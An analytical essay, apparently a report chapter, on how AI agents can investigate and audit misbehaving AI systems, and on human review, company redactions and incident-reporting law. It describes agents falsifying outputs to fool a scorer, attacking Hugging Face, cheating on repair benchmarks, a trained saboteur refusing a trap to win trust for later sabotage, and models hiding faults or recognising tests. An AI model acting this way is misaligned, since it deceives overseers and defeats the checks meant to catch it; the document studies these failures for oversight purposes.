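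Hiding all the reasoning would remove some of the best evidence in a transcript, such as the passages that helped METR confirm the falsified command outputs. Reasoning is most helpful when an agent openly describes its misconduct and most harmful when the agent has convinced itself of an excuse.

In an invented example, agents misbehave in 100 runs. In 60 of these, they admit it in their reasoning, and in the other 40 they justify it.

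| What the judge reads | Cases found among 60 admissions | Cases found among 40 justifications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reasoning as well | 57 | 8 | 65 |

On average, judges do better when they read the reasoning, but they also miss more than half of the justified cases they would have found without it. Totals alone would not show this loss. If investigators searched both with and without the reasoning and kept every case that either search found, they would have at least 77.

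The two searches need separate agents, because an agent that reads the reasoning first will have the excuse in its context when it tries to judge only the actions. A person, or an agent that sees both verdicts, could then examine the runs where the searches disagree. These should include many of the cases where a subject agent's account made its behaviour sound better than it was.

### Using a judge from another developer

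The measurements suggest that using a different developer's model reduces shared errors, but not enough to treat the two models as independent. On the exam questions, changing both the developer and the architecture removed about a third of the agreement above chance. Mixing models also helped in the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, but voting still achieved less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed.

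The unrelated model may also be weaker than the subject agent if the subject is one of the best models available. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' experiment, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves because they couldn't recognise a right answer to a question they had got wrong. A weak examiner might similarly report a subtle but legitimate step as a fault, or fail to follow a complicated attack.

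A weaker model can correctly answer some questions that a stronger one gets wrong. Goel and colleagues estimated how often this happens while training stronger models on the answers of weaker ones. If trained on the correct answers instead, the stronger models would have reached about 86% accuracy. Including the questions that only the weaker models got right raised that figure to about 89%, so the weaker models correctly answered roughly a fifth of the questions the stronger ones would still have missed. Both kinds of model were small, and the weaker ones had received extra training for each task, so the share could be quite different for a current analysis agent.

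How much an investigation gains depends on how it combines the two models. Suppose that 100 transcripts contain misconduct and that a strong model finds 80 of them. The investigator can add a second run of the same model or a weaker, unrelated model that finds only 60. With invented figures for the overlap, the results might be:

| Second reader | Found among the first reader's 80 | Found among the 20 it missed | Found by either | Found by both |
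|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | 78 | 2 | 82 | 78 |
| Weaker unrelated model | 52 | 8 | 88 | 52 |

A weaker, unrelated model is more useful for finding extra cases than for confirming the strong model's findings. It is the better choice if the investigator follows up every case that either model reports, although this method also produces more false alarms for people to check. If the investigator accepts only cases that both models report, the weaker model is a much worse choice, because 28 real cases would be rejected.

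Changing the analysis agent's model is also the wrong repair if the errors come from leniency or credulity. Investigators can look for the cause by planting known misconduct in copies of transcripts and changing one thing at a time. If the analysis agent finds a case only after they hide the subject agent's reasoning, it was probably believing the subject agent's account. If it finds the case only after they remove any mention of the consequences, leniency is more likely. If neither change helps but an equally capable unrelated model finds the case, the first model probably has a blind spot. A stronger unrelated model wouldn't show this, because it might find the case through skill alone.

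## Tests of auditing agents on models with known faults

An auditing agent with no incident to start from has to think of situations in which a model might misbehave, put the model in them, and notice any misbehavior. To measure how well agents do this, researchers plant a fault in a model, let an agent investigate without telling it what the fault is, and score its report.

The method began as an exercise for human auditors. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to identify it. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have about fifty strange preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. Its hidden objective was to satisfy these preferences. Three of the four teams identified the objective,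 and all three had access to the model's internals and training data.

Researchers can restart an agent on the same game hundreds of times, giving it different tools and comparing how often it succeeds. A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

### Combining many investigations

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that Anthropic built. The first, an investigator, played the same game as the human teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which translate some of the activity inside a model into readable form. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single investigations, and it tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and gave their findings to a higher-level agent, that agent found the objective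 42% of the time.

Combining audits helps because separate runs can get stuck on different ideas. According to Boyer (2025), who summarised the research for a reading group, the higher-level agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each had a 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right 75% of the time. The higher-level agent did much worse than that, so in many of its failures it probably had a correct report and didn't recognise it. A majority vote would have failed almost every time, since six or more of the ten reports would be right less than once in a thousand attempts. An investigator who combines audits therefore needs a way to test a suspicion that only one agent reports.

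The agent rarely won when it had neither the interpretability tools nor a tool that searched the training data by meaning. An outside auditor may lack both. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so its 42% win rate may be too high an estimate for an unfamiliar model.

The other two agents worked on ten models, each with written instructions to misbehave in a particular way. One agent received a description of the fault and built a test for it. Its test distinguished the faulty model from a normal one in 88% of runs. The other agent held hundreds of conversations without knowing what to look for, and found seven of the ten faults. A person still had to review the many conversations it marked as potentially concerning. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that both agents had trouble with subtle faults, such as self-promotion,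 and with faults that are hard to provoke.

### Petri and the evidence that summaries lost

Anthropic later released *Petri* (2025), a tool for audits of this kind. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. An auditing agent then plays the user, invents the tools the target model can call and the results they return, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores each conversation on 36 scales, such as deception and self-preservation. It first picks out quotations, then writes its summary from them, which made it much less likely to invent details.

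Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models from three developers took turns as auditor and judge. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. The scores are useful only for comparing models, because they depend on the situations the researchers chose.

Petri works best with specific instructions because models weren't very good at inventing a strategy, so it is less useful for finding faults nobody has thought of. Target models also responded to familiar plots. Some tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" such as putting sugar in candy or clean water in the ocean. A high score can therefore partly reflect a model's reaction to the plot.

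In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Petri on planted faults. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and added two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who normally does such audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and was over 97% confident about each saboteur.

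Working alone, the auditing agent exposed only one of the three models. It had provoked clear sabotage from the other two, and the summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly. But the overall report left it out, and the average scores for these two models looked like those of the harmless ones. Rare events barely change an average. For example, if 20 conversations score 10 and another 1,980 average 2, the mean is 2.08. The researcher found the evidence by sorting the conversations by score and reading the worst ones.

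In this case, evidence was lost as it passed up the delegation tree, and the remedy took one person two hours. The remedy worked partly because the saboteurs made no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that do only slightly worse work than they could to be much harder to catch, since each bad result would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would then have to compare average performance over many tasks.

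### Which tools helped

A test with three saboteurs can't show much about which tools work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 faults, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and invented citations. Each fault appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

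The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted fault. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
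| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three tools, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations that Petri had already produced | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. All three take the model out of the role in which it learned to hide its fault. User sampling worked very well on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. These models wrote as users who said they worked there, which prompted the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies. With this tool and its helper, the agent found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models. It rarely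 found the fault without the tool.

These tools helped only when another model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the auditing agent had text completion without that prompt-writing model, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs.

Some tools made the agent worse. One steered the target towards honesty by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's conversations helped the agent find one fault but distracted it from another. With them, it found models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs they used their questions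 to test ideas from the summaries. Two separate audits, one with Petri's conversations and one without, would probably find more than a single audit with them.

Agents can also misread the evidence they have. Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic during each conversation, which was the planted fault, but agents reported that the model was flattering the user. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one. An incident gives investigators an advantage because it suggests the hypothesis.

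The scoring rule was generous, because a run could count as successful with one correct guess and nine false ones. In a real audit, somebody would have to test all ten. The rule could also be unfair to the agent, because the original Llama model has faults of its own, and finding them doesn't count.

### Models trained not to confess

Newly planted faults are often easy to find because the model admits to them. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues had a program question each model until it confessed, and had another model rewrite the confessions as innocent answers. They then trained the model to imitate the innocent answers. A stronger form of the training also penalised the original confessions. Anthropic reports that models that had learned their fault from invented documents confessed on over half of the test prompts before this training and on fewer than 2% after the stronger form,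 although they still misbehaved.

How much this hindered the audit depended on how the model had learned its fault. In models that had learned from documents, the agent with text completion and the helper found 86.6% of the faults after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger training. In models that had learned from sample conversations demonstrating the fault and had also received the stronger training, the average success rate across all sets of tools was only 22.2%. Nine of the twelve added tools made the agent do worse than it did with ordinary chat, and the best improved its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

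Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training, which were easier to audit, but lowered it on models with the stronger training. A developer that tested its tools only on the easier models would have been misled about how well they work on harder ones.

### Agents that repair models

Agents can also try to remove a fault once an audit or an incident has exposed it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces faults such as political bias by training the model further. The largest test so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper was earlier titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a broader claim that fits the evidence less well.

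The study covered ten kinds of failure that already have public tests, including deception, made-up claims, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, four agents surveyed the literature. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared their results. They couldn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

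The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests. One low share reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method failed, whatever its score, if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

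Chen and colleagues also kept one test per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The researchers then used the hidden tests to choose among the leading methods. The chosen method still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and it improved results in Petri audits for almost every failure. The Petri audits are the least biased of these checks because nobody used them to select a method.

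For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct, because the researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best would typically appear about eight points better than it was. An error of that size couldn't explain the gap on deception, but the agents' chance to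 revise might. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability, as often happens with first attempts.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, which is a fairer test of the researchers' contribution. Both groups did about equally well.

### Does the repair reach the cause?

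A repair can pass every test and leave the cause in place. For example, AuditBench trained models not to confess their faults. To an agent that tested the models only by asking about their faults, this training would have looked like an almost complete fix, although the models still misbehaved.

The agents' repairs have also passed harder tests. They worked in situations the agents hadn't trained for, and Petri results improved as scores on the visible tests rose. But when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The repairs seem to have generalised largely because the agents worked with a variety of tests, and an investigator may have only one test after a new kind of incident.

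All of these checks measure behaviour soon after training. They don't show why the model misbehaved, and the agents didn't need to find out. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. Such a test would be informative because a repair that only suppresses a behaviour may fail when later training rewards that behaviour again. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack found that training had rewarded agents for cheating, so a model repaired in this way could relearn the fault if the rewards stayed the same.

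*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, automated research can look convincing and contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. This applies mostly to work whose quality is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues picked failures with public tests partly to avoid this problem, so their results give little information about failures without such tests. They suggest that future tools could turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. Automated repair after an incident would depend on that step, and an error in it would carry over into every repair the agents tried.

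Agents can also cheat on the tests they have. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. In ten it imitated a test's format in the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans (some agents did more than one of these). Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. Because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, it could have failed to recognize some cases, so 2.4% is probably a minimum.

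In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's Petri score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released after full training. But here the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The repaired model and the released one could still differ greatly in situations that Petri doesn't cover.

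### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Researchers plant a fault by training a model directly on it. According to work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, such narrow training changes a small part of the model in a way that is easy to read. A fault that develops gradually over long training on many tasks may not leave such a trace. The three saboteurs were also unusually easy to catch because their sabotage spread to some programming work unrelated to Anthropic.

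An agent's success on AuditBench depends heavily on how the faults were planted. The same agent, looking for the same 14 faults, succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a fault that training produced by accident, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often an audit would succeed on such a model.

Anthropic's agents have also found behaviours that nobody planted, such as Claude Opus 4's tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Boyer notes that the investigator found harmful content in production models but missed subtler behaviour such as blackmail. These cases suggest that skill at finding planted faults carries over at least partly to real ones, but they don't establish a success rate because nobody knows how many real faults the agents missed.

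Another approach is to use a real incident and grade agents against a human investigation of it. *How good are slop vestigators* does this with a message board that OpenAI's agents had set up on an obscure German wiki. Twelve models each wrote a report from the wiki's records, and a grader compared each report with 38 findings and the summary from the human report. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours.

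OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. To test whether this was bias towards OpenAI, the researchers replaced its name with Anthropic's throughout the records. OpenAI's models were still less likely to suggest an AI company, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own developer. A general tendency to avoid accusing any company would explain these results better than bias towards OpenAI, although a model might recognise the agents' writing style even with the name changed.

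Testing a model on a real incident avoids the problem of artificial faults but has other limitations. The model gets no credit for a true finding that the human investigators missed. It also receives a fixed set of records, whereas METR's team had to discover that most of its records were missing. A test based on one incident also can't show how the model would do on others.

### When the model recognises the test

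An audit measures how a model behaves in front of an auditor, whether its fault is real or planted, and that behaviour can be misleading. One of the three saboteurs received an unauthorised request to release another model and suspected a trap. It reasoned that refusing might earn trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. A well-behaved model would also have refused, so only the saboteur's written reasoning revealed its motive.

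Suppose, using invented rates, that a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. An audit would then find misbehaviour in 2% of tests. If further training taught the model to recognise 95% of tests and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall to 0.5%, so the training would appear to have removed three quarters of the problem. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any repair that made the model more aware of being tested. But their measure of awareness might miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

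Auditors can also make their tests harder to recognise. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a model that checks whether a situation is realistic. Together these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. The audits' average realism score, based on how hard they were to distinguish from genuine conversations, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

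Neither change made much difference to how badly most models behaved. This could mean that test awareness has little effect on these models, or that the tests were still too easy to recognise, since even the improved audits in Kissane and colleagues' experiment usually seemed less realistic than genuine use.

A model that detects a test can also look worse than it is. It may do something harmful because it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt, as the newer Claude models did when Anthropic simulated the PyPI attack. An auditor therefore can't assume that a measured rate of harmful behaviour is too low and adjust it upwards.

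Investigators can make tests more realistic by resuming a transcript from the incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The model may still be wrong about where it is, as Mythos 5 was in the original incident.

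## Human review, independence and legal duties

People have to decide whether to publish what AI agents find, no matter how many agents take part in an investigation. METR's three investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand pages of AI-written analysis. By a rough calculation, a team that size could verify very little of it.

### How much three people can check

Suppose each person works ten hours a day and spends half that time checking, which gives the team 90 hours for checking. Suppose also that each page of analysis makes five factual claims, and that it takes ten minutes to find the passage behind a claim and read enough of the transcript to understand it. The team can then check 540 of the 5,000 claims, or about 11%. If each claim takes half an hour, which may be more realistic for messages as cryptic as those in the Hugging Face attack, the team can check 180, or less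 than 4%.

Reading the transcripts themselves is far slower. If one transcript takes about 150 hours, the team would read about 60% of it in 90 hours, or about 0.06% of a thousand transcripts.

Random sampling makes a small number of checks more informative. If the team picks 540 claims at random and finds that 27 are wrong, the error rate in the whole analysis is probably between 3% and 7%. The team then knows how far to trust the analysis in general, but it hasn't identified the around 220 wrong claims among those it didn't check. If it finds no errors in the sample, a rule of thumb is that the true error rate is probably below three divided by the number of checks, which here is about 0.6%.

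Even with an error rate that low, a report could contain a serious mistake, because its main conclusions might depend on only 40 of the 5,000 claims. Checking all 40 at half an hour each would take 20 hours and leave 70 hours for a random sample of 420 others.

The team should also spread its sample over many documents, because one careless agent can get a whole document wrong. Suppose the analysis consists of 100 documents with 50 claims each, and every claim in one document is wrong. If the team checked 420 claims from across the collection, it would miss that document only about 1% of the time. If it instead checked eight whole documents, which would take about as long, it would miss the bad one 92% of the time.

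Checking a sample of the agents' claims can't reveal what the agents left out. Somebody also has to read parts of the transcripts that no agent selected, and even then rare behaviour is easy to miss. In 30 hours, one person could read 90 stretches of 5,000 words, out of about 450,000 such stretches in a thousand transcripts. If none of the 90 showed an agent deceiving a human, such deception could still occur in one stretch in thirty, or about 15,000 stretches.

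### When the checker trusts the analyst

These calculations assume that a person who checks a wrong claim will notice the error. People often miss it because of automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%.

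The radiologists saw the whole image, but an investigator checking a claim usually sees only a short passage, often chosen by the agent that made the claim. Some claims have a definite answer that anyone can look up, such as which agent posted a message. Automation bias is probably worst for claims about motive and intent, where the checker has to rely on judgement.

It would also distort the team's estimate of the error rate. Suppose 5% of the claims are wrong, but the checkers accept 60% of the wrong ones because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable. They would find about 11 errors among 540 claims instead of 27, and conclude that only 2% of the analysis was wrong.

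Investigators could measure this by planting false claims among the real ones. If the checkers catch eight out of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40%, and dividing 2% by 0.4 gives the true figure of 5%. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. With only 20 planted errors the correction is rough, and it works only if the planted errors are as convincing as the real ones.

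Changing the order of work takes less effort. The checker could read the passage and write down what happened before opening the agent's account. Someone who read about the malicious pull request this way would probably have written "used a stolen credential to submit harmful code" before seeing an analysis agent's excuses for it. This won't help if the agent picked a misleading passage.

### Who set the terms

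How much people can check also depends on what a company lets them see, ask and publish. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, and OpenAI set the period they covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose those dates because a model gained administrator access to its software store on the first, and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on the second. Those limits are sensible for an account of the attack, but they meant METR could not investigate the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

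OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, which asked whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. METR found that it had, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The agreement left out the matching question of how training had contributed. As a result, there is a detailed independent account of the benchmark's role, for which OpenAI shared responsibility with the benchmark's designers, but not of the role of training, for which OpenAI alone was responsible.

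On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind that asked for more than the agreement provided. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would establish what the agents did and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned repairs would remove them.

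| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate them | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit, some with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
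| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also suggested that the most thorough investigations remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is expensive, but it may be the only direct way to test whether particular training caused an incident. METR accepted that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI is best understood as one of these.

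### Who could edit the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It commented on drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. It also limited METR to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had over a hundred, so the public version paraphrases some. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

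Some of the redactions that the report notes make the work harder to check. For example, METR first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board, then lowered its estimate to 3–4% for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The lower figure fits METR's other evidence and may well be right, but outsiders can't examine the correction.

METR took no payment for the investigation, although it accepted the free credits it needed to run the analysis agents. But METR writes that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different without that concern.

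Reviews of Anthropic later in the year show that a company's formal powers do not reliably predict how much of a review it will remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of an internal document. Anthropic could have blocked the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

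In November, Anthropic had a narrower right, to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, probably because it concerned how the company speeds up its research, which competitors would like to know.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted material, and disagree with Anthropic in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

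Reviewers' right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers see where evidence is missing. A company veto over publication is more worrying because the public can't tell how many reviews the company has blocked. Reviewers who know about the veto may also soften their drafts without being asked.

### Voluntary access or a public investigator

Critics of these arrangements want a public investigator that can subpoena records and testimony. They cite air crash investigations in the United States, where the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and publishes its own findings. Manufacturers help to establish the facts but don't take part in the analysis. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over its wording.

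An investigator with similar powers could have chosen its own dates at OpenAI, asked about training, and published without OpenAI's approval. It might also have been able to demand access to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted that model, so a copy presumably still exists.

Subpoena power matters most when a company wants to keep an incident quiet, because a voluntary investigation can't begin until the company tells somebody about it. OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

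One argument for voluntary access is speed. METR's team arrived at OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed its role in the attack, while OpenAI was still investigating. A new public body might have needed more than eight days to agree on what it could demand. OpenAI's staff also explained how they had selected the transcripts and raised the team's rate limits tenfold. A subpoena can force a company to hand over a record, but investigators have to know the record exists before they can demand it. The collection grew from about 80 transcripts to about 1,300 because METR described the gaps and OpenAI was willing to fill them.

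Companies have also voluntarily given outside evaluators better terms. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

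In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it, The Straits Times reports. These terms address several weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that collecting material for METR has already led the company to find the transcripts containing its fourth incident.

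Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the access and the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture, but that publishing exactly what drives Anthropic's progress could help others go faster and increase the risks. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

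His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company should decide what to redact. A public investigator could see everything and withhold trade secrets itself, as regulators in other industries do. Cooperation would still be useful, so the best law might require an investigation and protect its scope, while still allowing the kind of informal help that METR received.

A public investigator would still face millions of pages of transcripts and would have to delegate most of the reading to AI. It would be freer to choose an unrelated model, but companies would object to sending their transcripts to a competitor's servers. Commercial models may also refuse to read attack logs, as Hugging Face found. The investigator could avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on its own machines, but that model might be weaker than the agents under investigation.

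### What the law requires

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to investigate serious incidents. They must also report these incidents, which include deaths and serious damage to property, to the national authority that supervises the market.

Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, according to the law firm Freshfields. The deadline is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 73*, sets a ten-day limit if someone has died. The provider may file an incomplete report and complete it later.

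The Hugging Face investigation shows why that option matters. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. By then, METR had made one visit, had transcripts covering about 30% of the relevant activity, and didn't know that some of them contained false outputs. A final report on that date would have been confident about the wrong things. (Article 73 probably wouldn't have applied to this attack, because agents taking an internal test aren't a high-risk product on the market.)

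After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. The most relevant rule for AI investigators, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

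An analysis agent with permission to change the system could break this rule without anyone intending it, for example by patching a suspected fault to see whether the problem disappears. A provider can reduce that risk by giving its agents read-only access to the original system and a copy to experiment on. The rule is less clear about emergency measures. When OpenAI replaced its software store and erased the agents' messages, it was trying to stop a problem, and a company in that position could argue that it wasn't investigating.

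The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, though Article 73 itself sets no period for keeping records. That minimum could be too short. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

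Article 55 is more relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the market. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does, such as five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also calls for companies to analyse the root cause.

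Two American states have passed laws for developers of the largest models:

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Duty to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or less in severe cases | The provider investigates |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | The provider documents the incident and possible corrective measures |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate duty |
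| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No separate duty |

California's 2025 law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

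What the agents were trying to do could determine whether that definition covers an incident like the Hugging Face attack. METR found that the agents falsified outputs to fool an automated scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people. A company could argue that fooling a scorer isn't an attempt to get around its controls, and a regulator could disagree. The legal duty would depend on a finding about intent, which analysis agents have been particularly unreliable at judging. An analysis agent that interprets the behavior too charitably could lead a company to conclude, in good faith, that it had nothing to report.

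None of these provisions addresses the use of AI in an investigation. A company may delegate all of the reading to the model under investigation without telling the regulator. The company remains legally responsible for the report, but a regulator who doesn't know how it reached a finding can't easily judge how much to trust the finding. The report could usefully include a short statement of which model did the analysis, how many records it covered, and how many of its findings a person had checked.

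### Which records to keep

Investigators can delegate more safely if the right records exist. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that developers keep logs of agents' actions, system documentation, and information about the agents' tools, and make these available to investigators on request. They sort the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction on a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request.

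Training rewards, impossible tasks, and the agents' mistaken belief that a scorer would read their transcripts all helped cause the Hugging Face attack. Transcripts don't show the rewards, so if a company kept every transcript but discarded its training records, later investigators would be less likely to identify the rewards as a cause.

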